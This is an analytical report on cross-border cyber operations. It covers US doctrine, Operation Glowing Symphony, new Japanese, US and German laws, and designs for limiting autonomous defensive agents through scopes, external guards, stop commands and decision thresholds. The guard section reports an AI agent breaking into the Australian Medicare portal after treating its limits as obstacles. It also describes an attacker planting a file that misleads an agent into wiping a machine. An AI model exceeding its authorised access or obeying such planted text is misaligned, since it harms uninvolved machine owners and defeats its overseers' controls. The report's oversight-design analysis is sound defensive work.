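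US military doctrine divides cyberspace into blue, red and grey space. Blue space is what the United States and its partners protect, red space is what an adversary owns or controls, and grey space is everything else. An adversary "controls" a machine if it can direct the machine's operations to the exclusion of others. A server in the Netherlands that Russian military intelligence controls is therefore red, even though the Netherlands is an ally.

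In the hospital example, the rented server in C is probably red and the hijacked router in B grey, because the router's owner still uses it. The colours describe who commands a machine, but the host state's rights depend on where the machine is. A planner who treated red as permission to act would feel freest in C, the country with the least connection to the dispute. An adversary can also enlarge red space by renting more servers.

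The same reasoning would let other states act on American machines. Rudd notes that foreign adversaries often work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. An ally with its own version of the doctrine would have the same reason to disrupt machines on those networks as the United States has to disrupt servers in Europe.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented operation of this kind began in 2016, before Cyber Command adopted the doctrine, and aimed to disrupt the Islamic State's online propaganda. People planned it and carried it out by hand, so it shows what careful operators did to limit their effects, not what an autonomous agent would do.

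NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019) recounts how a Marine reservist working at the NSA noticed that ISIS distributed its material through just ten core accounts and servers. Operators got into the network partly by emailing members malicious links, then spent months mapping it.

The ten nodes were on servers around the world, outside Syria and Iraq, next to data belonging to other people. The task force had to convince Defense Department officials and members of Congress that it could remove the group's material without disturbing the other data. It spent months on small missions showing that it could attack the group's content on a server that also held something as vital as hospital records. The method also helped, because an operator who logs in with a propagandist's password and deletes that account's files is much less likely to affect other customers than one who wipes the server.

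However precise the operation was, U.S. officials still had to decide whether to tell the countries concerned. In *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, Nakashima (2017) reports that the Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting the material. The CIA director, the secretary of state, the FBI director and the director of national intelligence all wanted to notify these countries, especially allies, because they feared losing cooperation on law enforcement, intelligence and counterterrorism.

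The defense secretary, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that their existing authority did not require them to give notice. They expected no harmful collateral effects and worried that a leak would warn the target and reveal US capabilities to other adversaries. Germany was especially contentious because Snowden's disclosures about NSA interception of Chancellor Merkel's calls had already strained relations. One former official asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning.

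The National Security Council argued for weeks. Cyber Command had meant to start at the end of September 2016 but began in November. The United States notified about 15 countries and acted in only five or six. Nakashima does not say whether all five or six were among the 15. Germany received some form of notice, according to Smeets, but the United States did not ask for its consent in advance, which caused much frustration there.

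Cyber Command complained about the process in papers that have since been declassified. CyberScoop quotes a briefer who called the arrangements for deconfliction (checking that one agency's operation won't spoil another's) "too immature to execute". Cabinet-level talks took so long that they delayed some missions.

On the first night, operators logged in as members of the group, changed passwords and deleted files. Once they had the ten nodes, they worked through the remaining targets for another five or six hours. In later phases they made their interference look like slow downloads and failed logins, so that members would blame their equipment or each other. NPR reports no damage to other customers, but anyone affected might not have known who was responsible, as with the Retadup clean-up.

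Accounts of the results conflict. The Washington Times (2020) reports that Cyber Command's own assessments, 30 and 120 days after the launch, found the operation had "successfully contested ISIL in the information domain". US intelligence officers concluded after about a month that the effect was short-lived at best, because the group restored material or moved it to new servers. Three people who knew the after-action reports told NPR that most of the group's media servers were down after six months and that it had been unable to rebuild them.

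These findings may partly reflect different standards of success. A former defence official told Nakashima that Cyber Command tended to count a temporary disruption as success, while intelligence analysts wanted proof of a lasting effect. The National Security Archive (2018) made a partial, preliminary judgement that the strategy was working, based on a sizeable fall in the group's output. But the research firm Flashpoint found that propaganda releases had started to drop in mid-October, before the operation began. The group was also losing territory, and many of its cameramen and editors were being killed. The operation removed material and locked people out, but nobody has separated its lasting effect from that of the war.

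### Smeets's objection and the reply to it

Smeets argues that Cyber Command's attempts to cause friction for adversaries may cause as much friction with allies. He is most concerned about allies outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An ally that loses trust may not say so, so the damage would be hard to see.

Adversaries could make the problem worse on purpose. Smeets suggests that Russia, given a choice, would use relays in countries that are close to the United States but don't want the US military disrupting systems on their networks. Russia would not need to forge any evidence to do this. The United States would have to either leave the relay alone or offend its ally, and both outcomes would suit Russia.

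Such operations can also destroy intelligence that an ally is collecting. Smeets recalls that Five Eyes agencies once gathered information about a French espionage platform that was probably operating in adversaries' networks in the Middle East. Several friendly services may be watching the same machine without all knowing about one another. If one of them wipes it, the others lose their view of the adversary.

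The main objection to consultation is that it takes too long. Smeets accepts that nobody can spend two months discussing a command server that may move within days. He also accepts that some countries can't defend their own networks and may welcome American help. General Paul Nakasone argued for operating beyond home networks when he led Cyber Command, saying "if we are only defending in 'blue space' we have failed."

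The need for speed is a good reason not to notify an ally when a server is about to move or an attack is under way, but it doesn't apply well to Glowing Symphony, whose planners spent months inside the group's network. It is also hard to reconcile with a doctrine of acting before an attack, since the preparatory stage is when there is most likely to be time to call an ally. The risk of leaks is a better reason not to notify allies, although Nakashima mentions no leak from any of the 15 countries.

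Smeets's evidence is also limited. When he wrote, the German server was the only known precedent, and the German government's frustration does not show that it withheld cooperation afterwards. But his point about relays doesn't depend on that case. Any state that acts on some allies' networks and not others gives attackers a reason to use the networks it avoids.

### Hunting at the host's invitation

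Cyber Command also works on foreign networks with the host's agreement. In a "hunt forward" mission, a US team looks for intruders on a partner country's network, which helps the host and teaches the United States about tools an adversary may use against it. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America* quotes a Cyber Command officer who described the whole point as learning something on another nation's network and bringing it home. The teams' findings often lead to the public release of malware samples, which lets other defenders protect themselves.

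Rudd reported more than two dozen of these missions in 2025, and over a hundred deployments to more than 30 countries in recent years. C4ISRNET's *Secretive US cyber force deployed 22 times to aid foreign governments* reports 22 deployments in 2023, so the annual number has not grown much. Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions of all kinds in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Rudd did not explain what counts as a mission, so this total may not be comparable with the two dozen.

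An invitation largely removes the dispute over sovereignty. It also lets the team consult people who know what each machine does, which an agent striking from abroad can't do. But a team has to negotiate access and often travel, and C is unlikely to have invited A before the attack on A's hospitals. The team also learns a lot about the host's networks, which some governments will not accept.

States can also disrupt servers together, as police forces did against Emotet. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* describes Operation Eastwood, in which 19 countries disrupted more than 100 servers worldwide in 2025, at least temporarily. The servers belonged to NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic. Like the botnet clean-ups, such operations take so long to prepare that they can't stop an attack already in progress.

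### When agents make the contact

Cyber Command has strong reasons to automate. In September 2026, Sutton said the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Adversaries are also automating. Just Security cites Anthropic's assessment that a Chinese state-sponsored group automated 80–90% of an operation against roughly thirty targets in 2025.

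The published US plans do not include agents that act abroad on their own. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, but such teams defend the military's own systems. Rudd also lists "exploitation" and "maneuver" among the uses of AI, which sounds less limited to the military's own networks, but he does not say how much the software decides.

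Sutton wants AI to take over "lower risk" work so that people can concentrate on specialised tasks. Whether an action abroad counts as lower risk depends on which risk she means. Deleting malware from a router in B may be technically safe but still cause a dispute with B's government.

More actions would leave less time to consult about each one. If agents raised the number of missions from 8,000 to 80,000 a year, and one in ten touched a machine in an allied country, there would be about 22 such missions a day. The US government needed weeks to decide whom to notify about a single operation, and no foreign ministry could carefully consider 22 requests a day. The United States would have to either reach standing agreements with its allies or stop asking them.

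Agents from two allied states might also meet on the same server. In the hospital example, B's intelligence service might already have an agent on the command server in C, copying the attacker's instructions to warn B's power companies. If A's agent wipes the server, B loses that source of warning. Or A's agent might see B's agent log in from a machine that B rented under a false name, and mistake it for a second attacker. A's agent could then disable B's machine, and B's agent might respond. No such encounter is publicly known, but two covert agents would have few ways to recognise each other.

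A shared list of servers that each ally wants left alone would prevent some of this, but it would also reveal where each ally is spying. Hashing the addresses, which scrambles them with a one-way function, would not keep them secret, because an ally could hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches. Cryptographic methods called private set intersection can show two parties only the entries that appear on both lists. Even then, an ally could submit a long list of guesses to learn what the other is watching, so the system would need to limit how many addresses each side can check.

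An agent could also pass the target to someone else. C4ISRNET (2020) found in the Glowing Symphony papers that Cyber Command had proposed giving allied partners target information, which it normally holds closely, so that they could act on it. If the partner is the host state, its authorities can act on their own territory. In the hospital example, A's agent could leave the router to B's agency, but A would have to accept that B may look at the evidence and decide to do nothing.

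## National rules on who may authorise action abroad

A's own law determines who in A may order a strike and on what conditions, while international law determines whether the strike wrongs B or C. Japan and Germany have passed laws on this authority since 2025, and a US presidential memorandum created a programme for hired companies in August 2026. Public accounts of all three measures describe decisions by officials, so applying the measures to a defensive agent takes some interpretation.

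### Japan

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed two laws that let the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, enter a machine used in a cyberattack and delete or stop the malicious program on it. According to Yamaguchi, the police may do this when they find or suspect an attack and urgently need to act because it could otherwise seriously harm people's lives, health or property. They can also tell whoever runs the machine to remove the program.

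The attack need not have started. The government gave parliament the example of devices infected with dormant malware that regularly contacts its command server, so the attacker could use it at any moment. This condition is broad, since many botnets spend long periods in that state.

The military has a narrower role. It can protect its own computers and, if the United States asks, those of US forces in Japan. It needs an order from the prime minister to protect anyone else's. The prime minister can give this order only if the attack comes from outside Japan, is exceptionally organised and planned, and threatens important systems badly enough to endanger the country or its people. The military's special skills or information must also be indispensable, and the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, must have requested the operation or agreed to it. The prime minister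 sets a time limit and other conditions, and the military always acts jointly with the police.

Both forces normally need prior approval from an independent committee. If there is no time to get it, they may act first and notify the committee afterwards, and the committee then reviews whether the measure was appropriate. Before acting on a machine abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister, and the committee takes the result into account. Yamaguchi describes an exception to committee approval for urgent cases, but none to the consultation.

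If the hospitals in the example were Japanese, a police operation against the server in C would therefore involve the foreign minister and, unless the case was urgent, the committee. A military operation would also involve the prime minister, the defence minister and the commission.

The government told parliament that it did not envisage measures that cause physical damage or loss of function, or otherwise much affect a machine's normal operation. Deleting malware from the router in B stays within those limits. On the server in C, the police could probably delete the program that controls the attack but not wipe the whole machine, and the attacker might reinstall the program within the hour. Yamaguchi cautions that declaring an intention to limit the effects is not enough, and recommends testing each measure in advance.

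The authorities must also notify the machine's administrator. Such a notice would have helped the accounting firm when A wiped its server by mistake, because the firm first had to discover that a government was involved. But the notice does not go to the host state, and the owner of a hijacked home router may be hard to find from an IP address.

Japan's planners expected that some states would regard these measures as violations of sovereignty. The government's expert panel concluded that necessity would be easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures, which require proof of an earlier wrong by the other state. Sakai (2024), a law professor at Waseda University, made the same argument in slides he presented to the panel, *アクセス・無害化措置と国際法の関係*. He pointed out that if Japan acts to prevent an attack, there is no damage yet against which to judge a countermeasure's proportionality. His examples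 of perils that might justify a plea of necessity include a halt to all rail traffic and tampering with medical information that endangers public health. He also warned that states might invoke necessity too readily, and that Japan could be the target of other countries' active defence.

The dormant botnet is a difficult case for this approach. Yamaguchi thinks the peril could count as imminent if the attacker can strike at any moment. If investigators don't know what the malware does or what would trigger it, the plea is much weaker, although the police might still consider the matter urgent under Japanese law.

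### The United States

President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* on 12 August 2026. It creates a programme in which the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security contracts vetted American companies to break into foreign systems and spy on, disrupt or destroy them. The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. The memorandum does not require that an attack be under way or that the action be urgent.

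The US government argues that it has made too little use of American companies' skills, scale and speed. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), emphasises groups that attack Americans from other countries. American police can rarely arrest these people, so disrupting their servers may be the only practical way to interfere with them.

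The programme excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, but officials must assume a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that takes half its work from an intelligence service would still qualify as a target. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that the line between criminal hackers and the government is difficult to draw in Russia. The assumption is therefore likely to matter often.

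Assuming that a gang is private also makes the operation harder to justify abroad. A countermeasure requires a wrongful act by a state, and the United States can hardly approve an operation on the assumption that the gang is private, then call it an arm of the state in response to a complaint. It would have to rely on consent or necessity instead, or argue that the operation did not violate sovereignty.

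Two executive directors, one from each department, run the programme. A company may act only after they have reviewed the proposed operation and approved it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) notes that the memorandum leaves open whether someone else may approve such an operation.

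The word "likely" allows a good deal of collateral damage. If there is a 5% chance that a server in C also runs an ambulance dispatch system, disabling the server is not likely to kill anyone. The list of barred outcomes does not include destroying an accounting firm's files.

The State Department takes part in deconfliction, along with the Treasury, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so American diplomats have a chance to object. Deconfliction does not require anyone to consult the host state. The memorandum requires the programme to comply with US international obligations, and the Justice Department must check that any operation raising questions under international law has any authorisation it needs. How much this protects C depends on what the United States thinks it owes C, and the US position on sovereignty is less strict than most allies' positions.

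If a company discovers that an operation has gone beyond its approved limits, it must stop, limit the consequences and immediately notify the programme's managers, who tell the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples are accidentally targeting an American, or a system that is in the United States or controlled by an American. These are only examples, so the duty should also apply if a company approved to act on a server in C hits a router in B. But the memorandum does not require anyone to tell B or the router's owner. If the company stays within its limits and still damages a neighbouring customer in C, this rule does not require it to stop. If it comes to believe that an approved operation may cause death, serious injury or a use of force, it must notify the managers immediately, but the memorandum does not expressly require it to stop.

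The departments may require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum does not set this money aside for foreign victims, and it gives nobody a right to sue the United States. Cooper and Chertoff add that the memorandum does not address foreign hacking laws or civil suits by third parties, so a company could still be prosecuted in the host state for an approved operation.

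The directors had until 11 October 2026 to establish detailed procedures. The memorandum does not require them to publish the procedures, parts of which must conform to a classified annex. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) also notes that the annex exists. Even if the departments publish the procedures, host states may not be able to see how the United States weighs their interests.

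French commentators have objected strongly to cyberattacks by private companies. Puel (2026), in *Le nouveau projet de Trump ?*, argues that the White House directly threatens "notre souveraineté" (our sovereignty) by authorising companies to carry out cyberattacks on its behalf. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, considers private hack-backs unacceptable from France's perspective and thinks no country should allow them. Neither text is a French government statement, but Puel's objection fits the government's 2019 position, which treats any effect on French territory as a breach of sovereignty and covers people acting on a state's instructions.

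The objection to private hack-backs applies less to the programme, which Cooper and Chertoff compare to ordinary defence contracting because a company can act only for the government and under its supervision. That supervision also makes it easier to hold the United States responsible for the company's acts. It makes little difference to the owner of a foreign server whether a civil servant or a contractor wiped it, but a contractor paid for each operation has a reason to propose more.

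### Germany

Germany's parliament has approved the powers, which were still a proposal when much of the criticism appeared. The cabinet adopted the draft in May 2026, and *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the Bundestag, the lower house, for 12 November. The governing parties passed the bill, and *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 20 November that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had also approved it. A German law needs the federal president's signature and publication before it takes effect.

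The German law gives new powers to the Federal Police, the federal criminal police (BKA) and the BSI, the government's cyber security agency. *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) lists the measures as banning the operation of systems that may pose a risk, redirecting traffic, and reading, deleting or changing data. heise online's *Permission for Hackback* reports that the BKA will be able to disrupt or destroy attackers' systems. Digital Watch's *Germany approves draft law expanding cyber defense powers for federal authorities* reports that the cabinet's draft covered systems outside Germany.

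Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt presented these powers as a way to strike back and neutralise a threat. The economic argument for them rests on the damage from cyberattacks. *Germany's new Cyber Active Defense Law*, a statement by the Berlin think tank interface, cites an estimate of €267 billion a year, but this does not show how much of the damage the BKA could prevent by disabling servers abroad. A better argument is that German police already took part in the 2021 Emotet clean-up, and operations under a law that defines such powers are easier to review than improvised ones.

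In the interface statement, Sven Herpig objects that the draft sets a relatively low threshold for action and expands the agencies' powers without fixing known weaknesses in how Germany divides responsibility for cyber security. Overlapping powers could cause trouble abroad. If the BKA and the Federal Police both pursue the same botnet, one may delete evidence that the other is collecting, or C may get two different explanations from Berlin.

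Germany's constitution separates police work from military defence, but it may not be clear which a cyberattack calls for. Grünewald (2026), in *Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung*, describes this separation as a structural obstacle and proposes giving the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) provisional responsibility initially. This is a practical answer to the attribution problem, since somebody has to be in charge before anyone knows whether the attacker is a gang or a foreign army. It doesn't settle what happens to an operation already in progress when the attacker turns out to be an army.

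In *Germany’s Proposed Hack-Back Powers and Outsourced Surveillance Are Testing Constitutional Limits*, Ruf (2026) warns that the reforms could let intelligence services both watch and act in secret. Her warning applies most directly to a separate 732-page bill that would give Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services what Dobrindt called "active, operational powers". The Record reported that the cabinet had approved the bill but parliament had not yet passed it. GFF, the civil-liberties organisation Ruf works for, told the broadcaster DW that letting the foreign service carry out active cyber operations "blurs the constitutional boundaries" between intelligence, police and military. The objection also matters to other countries, because a host state is less likely to hear about an operation by a secret service than one by the police.

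The German internet industry association eco objects, for more technical reasons, to measures that interfere with routing (the path traffic takes) and the domain name system. It warns of "considerable potential for abuse" and argues that building in ways to intervene makes networks easier to manipulate. The No-IP seizure supports part of this concern, because a redirection that a judge had approved cut off millions of legitimate names. A German order to redirect a domain could likewise affect users abroad even if every company that carried it out was in Germany, so a foreign-policy check that applied only to foreign machines would not cover it.

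### The steps compared

Reports on the passage of the German law do not specify who must approve a measure abroad, whether a court has a role, or whom the authorities must notify, so the table leaves those points open.

| Step | Japan | United States (company programme) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack or suspected attack, with urgent risk of serious harm | Cyber-enabled crime by a foreign group | Cyberattack, with a threshold that critics of the draft called low |
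| Decision-maker | Police, or prime minister for most military action; committee approves | Two executive directors, in writing | BSI, BKA or Federal Police; internal approval unclear |
| Permitted act | Delete or stop the malicious program, with little other effect | Spy, disrupt or destroy, short of the barred outcomes | Redirect traffic; read, change or delete data; disrupt or destroy systems |
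| Foreign-policy check | Prior consultation with the foreign minister | Deconfliction that includes the State Department | Unclear |
| Duty to stop | Time limit in the prime minister's order; no separate duty in Yamaguchi's account | When an operation exceeds its approved limits | Unclear |
| Duty to notify | The machine's administrator, and the committee after urgent action | The programme's managers and the Justice Department | Unclear |

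Japan, Germany and the United States all rely heavily on law enforcement, mostly for domestic reasons. Japan's government describes its measures as police action, which distinguishes them from self-defence. Germany's constitution makes it difficult to give the task to the armed forces in peacetime. In the United States, the main hacking law exempts authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and Cooper and Chertoff explain that the company programme relies on that exemption. Although relying on law enforcement makes these operations easier to defend at home, it makes them harder to defend abroad, because under the Tallinn Manual, policing another state's territory without its consent violates sovereignty even if it does no harm.

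### Whether an agent may act before a person approves

Under the US programme, an autonomous agent may not act on its own authority, because a company needs written approval before it takes any action, however urgent. The programme's memorandum doesn't define how much one approval can cover. Approval to act against one named server leaves the agent little to choose, but approval to act against every server that joins a particular botnet in the next 30 days would let it pick targets that no official has seen. The memorandum does not clearly forbid this, and its general instruction to use automation where appropriate does not clearly permit it. The approval requirement applies only to this programme, since the US military conducts its own operations under separate rules.

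Companies have a financial reason to keep their agents within what the government approved. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits would be operating outside government supervision, and that the company could face significant liability. They cite a recent Supreme Court decision under which contractors cannot claim immunity for conduct that the government did not order or authorise. Even for approved operations, no court has ruled directly on whether the exemption in the hacking law protects a private company. But liability depends on someone noticing the violation. The duty to stop begins when the company discovers the problem, and an agent could act on hundreds of machines before anyone reads its logs.

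In Japan, the urgent exception lets the police act without the committee's prior approval, but it does not necessarily let software act without a police officer. The law gives the power to the police and the military, and it is at best uncertain whether an officer who switched on an agent last week has "taken" the measure the agent carries out today. If the target machine is abroad, the foreign minister must also be consulted first, so an agent could act within seconds only if that consultation had already taken place, perhaps about a known campaign and a list of servers. Yamaguchi recommends preparing response plans for different scenarios in advance, but does not address whether one consultation could cover a category of future attacks.

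Agents could also make the exception for urgent cases routine. If software can respond in two seconds, there is never time to ask a committee first, so almost every case looks urgent. The police could prevent this by using the exception only when isolating the victim's own machines has failed.

German law is less clear. The federal Administrative Procedure Act generally allows software to issue a binding order by itself only where a law permits this and the authority has no discretion. A ban on running a server would normally involve discretion, so a person would have to decide. Deleting data directly on a foreign machine is not a formal order, so that rule may not apply. In that case, the approval requirements in the new law would determine whether the BKA could leave the deletion to a software agent.

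If country A had any of these systems, its agent would have no clear authority to disable the server in country C within seconds of first detecting it. Under the US programme, officials could approve action on a server that investigators had already identified and leave the timing to the agent. Japanese law might allow this too. The approval would need to expire quickly, because rented servers pass from one customer to another.

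## Building limits of place, target and effect into a defensive agent

An official who approves an action and leaves the timing to an agent relies on the agent to stay within the approval. Software can't check whether it is following an instruction like "stop the attack without harming uninvolved parties". Taken literally, that instruction also forbids almost any action, because the owner of the router in B is an uninvolved party and deleting the malware might ruin the router. People in A have to decide beforehand how much risk to that owner they will accept, and express the decision as limits that a program can test.

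A *scope* is the set of targets, places, actions, effects and times that an agent's authorisation covers. A *guard* is a separate component that compares each action the agent proposes with the scope and blocks anything outside it. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend a similar policy, which they call bounded autonomy. In their electricity-grid scenario, software may isolate parts of the network, reroute traffic and block outside addresses, but it may not operate physical switches without a person's authorisation. An engineer still has to turn this policy into specific rules.

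### Turning an instruction into a scope

Suppose A and B have a standing agreement on home routers. The scope for A's agent might then look like this, with invented figures. (A port is a numbered channel through which a program receives traffic.)

| Limit | Rule | Where the guard gets the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Home customers of certain internet providers; no hospitals, public bodies or emergency services | A list that B signs digitally |
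| Place | Address ranges that B has named | The same list, rather than a location database |
| Action | Delete the malware, or block the ports it uses | A fixed menu of commands |
| Effect | Only router models and software versions that A has tested; connection down for two minutes at most | The router's reply to a query, and A's test records |
| Duration | Agreement ends on 31 December; blocks lapse after 24 hours | The guard's clock |
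| Rate | Five routers in the first hour, then 50 a day | One counter for all copies of the agent |

The scope allows two kinds of action on one kind of machine, which A and B have agreed is safe enough. It doesn't mention harm or involvement.

The rate limit is needed because even a well-tested command may fail on some machines. If deletion ruins a particular model, a limit of five routers an hour means that five households, rather than thousands, lose their connection before somebody looks at the results. A single counter has to cover all copies of the agent together, since 200 copies each cleaning five routers an hour would reach 1,000.

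Each check returns yes, no or unknown. The guard allows an action only if every answer is yes, so an unknown blocks it just as a no does. This default would stop most actions on the server in C, because A usually can't find out who else uses the machine. Attackers can learn to exploit this by preferring machines about which little is known. A can tolerate that as long as isolation and blocking at home hold the attack off.

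### Keeping the guard outside the model

A language model may not follow an instruction every time, so putting the scope in the agent's instructions would be simpler but may not be enough. An agent pursuing a goal may also treat a limit as an obstacle. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal did so after failing to get data from another institute.

An attacker also writes part of what a defensive agent reads. For example, the attacker could leave a file on the hijacked router claiming that the machine belongs to A and that the agent may wipe it. A model might act on that claim, but the claim can't affect a guard that never reads the file.

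The separation works only if the agent has no other route to the foreign machine. The guard must hold the passwords and keys, and all traffic to foreign targets must pass through it. It should accept a proposal only as a form that names one target and one action from the menu. If the agent could submit a program of its own, the guard would have to predict what that program would do, which is far harder. The guard must also look up the facts itself. If it relied on the agent's statement that the router is in B, it would miss any error in that statement.

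Suppose the agent proposes to delete the malware from the router in B.

1. The guard confirms that "delete" is on the menu and that the agreement with B is still in force.
2. It finds the router's address in B's signed list, in a range that an internet provider uses for home customers. This satisfies the limits on owner and place.
3. It reads the counter. The agent has cleaned two routers in its first hour, so a third is allowed.
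4. It asks the router for its model and software version, a query that B has agreed to. A has tested the model but not this version of its software, so the likely effect is unknown.
5. It refuses, records the reason and sends the case to a duty officer. Meanwhile the agent blocks the router's address at A's own border.

Even if deletion would have been harmless, the officer can't overrule the guard, because B agreed only to tested versions. The officer can ask B for permission, or ask engineers to test the version, after which the same proposal would pass. This assumes that the guard works as its designers intended, which somebody has to establish separately.

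### Approval, reversal and stopping

Where no standing agreement exists, A could require a person to approve every action on a foreign machine, though this approval would not replace the host state's consent. Each approval should cover one target and one action, and lapse after perhaps 15 minutes because the facts may change. The approver should see both the agent's recommendation and what the guard could not establish. An officer who receives 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each and will probably approve most of them unread.

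If several actions would work, the scope can require the agent to choose the one that is easiest to reverse. Ideally the owner can undo the change without A's help, for example by restarting the router, since the owner may not know that A was involved. But reversing the action can't undo harm that people suffered while the machine was down.

The agent's authority should expire, and so should the changes it makes. A could issue permission that lasts one minute and renew it for as long as the agent stays in contact. If the link fails, the agent loses its authority within a minute. A stop command works only if it arrives, but it lets an officer who sees something wrong halt the agent at once. Stopping halfway through a change to a router's settings could break the router, so the command should let the agent finish or undo the current step but not start another. B's officials could also have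 a stop command, limited to machines in B.

### How sure the agent has to be

An action can be within the scope and still not be worth the risk. Let *p* be the probability that the target is right, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *H* the harm of acting if it is wrong. (The italic *B* is a quantity and has nothing to do with state B.) The expected gain from acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, and the gain from leaving the machine alone is zero. Acting is therefore better only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

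*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

The probability *p* that the target is right must exceed 0.5 if the harm equals the benefit, and 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit. An agent may greatly overestimate *p*, as did the classifiers that were about 90% sure of the wrong Russian unit in the WhisperGate test.

The benefit *B* includes only the damage that the action prevents beyond what A can prevent at home. If blocking has already stopped 95% of the damage, only the remaining 5% counts. The action may also cause some harm *K* even when the target is right, for instance to other customers on the same hardware. The threshold then becomes (*H* + *K*) / (*B* + *H*). With *B* = 1, *H* = 9 and *K* = 0.5, *p* must exceed 0.95. If *K* is as large as *B*, even certainty about the target is not enough to justify the action.

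A can often wait, too. Suppose that an hour's delay loses part of the benefit, *c*, but tells A for certain whether the target is right. A would then act only if it is, so waiting is worth *p*(*B* − *c*). Acting at once is better only if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* exceeds that, which gives:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *c*)

This is the earlier threshold with the cost of delay in place of the benefit. If the harm is nine times the benefit and an hour's delay loses a tenth of the benefit, *p* must exceed about 0.989. If A has only a 50% chance of getting an answer within the hour, the threshold is still about 0.978. It falls back to 0.9 if A is certain to get an answer but waiting would lose the whole benefit.

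Under the invented figures used earlier for the hospital example, a flag on the server in C is as likely to be wrong as right, so *p* is 0.5. With the harm at nine times the benefit, disabling the server at once has an expected loss of four times the benefit. Waiting an hour for the hosting company to identify its customer has an expected gain of 0.45 times the benefit, if a tenth of the benefit is lost in the meantime. A should isolate the hospitals' computers and wait. If isolation endangered patients and the delay lost nine-tenths of the benefit, the threshold for acting at once would drop to about 0.91, still far above 0.5.

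A is nearly certain that the attack passes through the router in B, but less sure of the effect of deletion. Deletion adds little benefit beyond blocking the router's address at the border. If ruining a router does 20 times as much harm as that added benefit is worth, deletion is worthwhile only if it ruins fewer than one router in 20.

The formula is awkward because A chooses the numbers while people in C bear much of the harm. It also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm, whereas on Arimatsu and Schmitt's reading of necessity, serious harm to C's essential interests rules out the action whatever A stands to gain. The guard should therefore apply the scope first and use the threshold only to hold back actions that the scope permits. A rate limit is still necessary, because an agent that acts 1,000 times at a *p* of 0.95 would hit 50 wrong targets on average.

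### The KV Botnet operation

In December 2023 the FBI applied most of these limits in an operation that people planned and ran. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says China sponsors, had infected hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. It relayed its traffic through them, which made the traffic appear to come from ordinary addresses near its victims. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models so old that the manufacturers no longer issued security updates.

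In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, the FBI asked a federal judge in Texas for permission to clean infected computers. Rule 41(b)(6)(B), written with botnets in mind, lets one judge authorise remote searches of infected computers across five or more court districts. The owners were innocent, but the FBI pointed out that US courts have long allowed searches of innocent people's property for evidence of a crime.

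The FBI planned to find the routers by using the botnet's own command for requesting an infected router's address, its ports and the addresses of the machines controlling it. A router without the malware would not respond. The FBI would then clean only routers in the United States. A companion FBI affidavit describes the command as effective on infected routers "worldwide", and Yamaguchi takes this to mean that the FBI picked out the American routers from infected ones around the world. The public versions of the affidavits are partly redacted and don't show how the FBI established which country a router was in. If it queried foreign routers to do so, the limit of place covered the deletion but not the query, and the query might break the African Union's rule against unauthorised access. A guard should check a device's location before the agent sends it any message.

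The FBI tested the delete command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet, and reported that the command left legitimate files alone. It excluded other makes. It also planned several changes to keep the hackers out:

- stop the process that gave the hackers an encrypted connection to the router;
- block traffic between the router and the machines controlling it, using ports that the router did not normally need;
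- where necessary, make any remaining malware communicate only with itself.

The FBI would not install software, collect content or remove any other malware. An owner could undo the protective changes by restarting the router, but this would expose it to infection again.

The warrant application requested permission to repeat these steps for 14 days. It also requested a delay in notifying owners of up to 60 days after the operation, because early disclosure might have let the hackers destroy evidence or alter the malware. The FBI would then ask internet providers to tell their customers, and would publish a notice so that owners knew they could reverse the changes.

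The US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* reported in January 2024 that the operation had removed the malware from hundreds of routers without affecting their legitimate functions, though the department was describing its own work. The department also warned that the cleaned routers remained vulnerable and urged owners to replace them. Making the changes reversible had therefore made the repair less durable.

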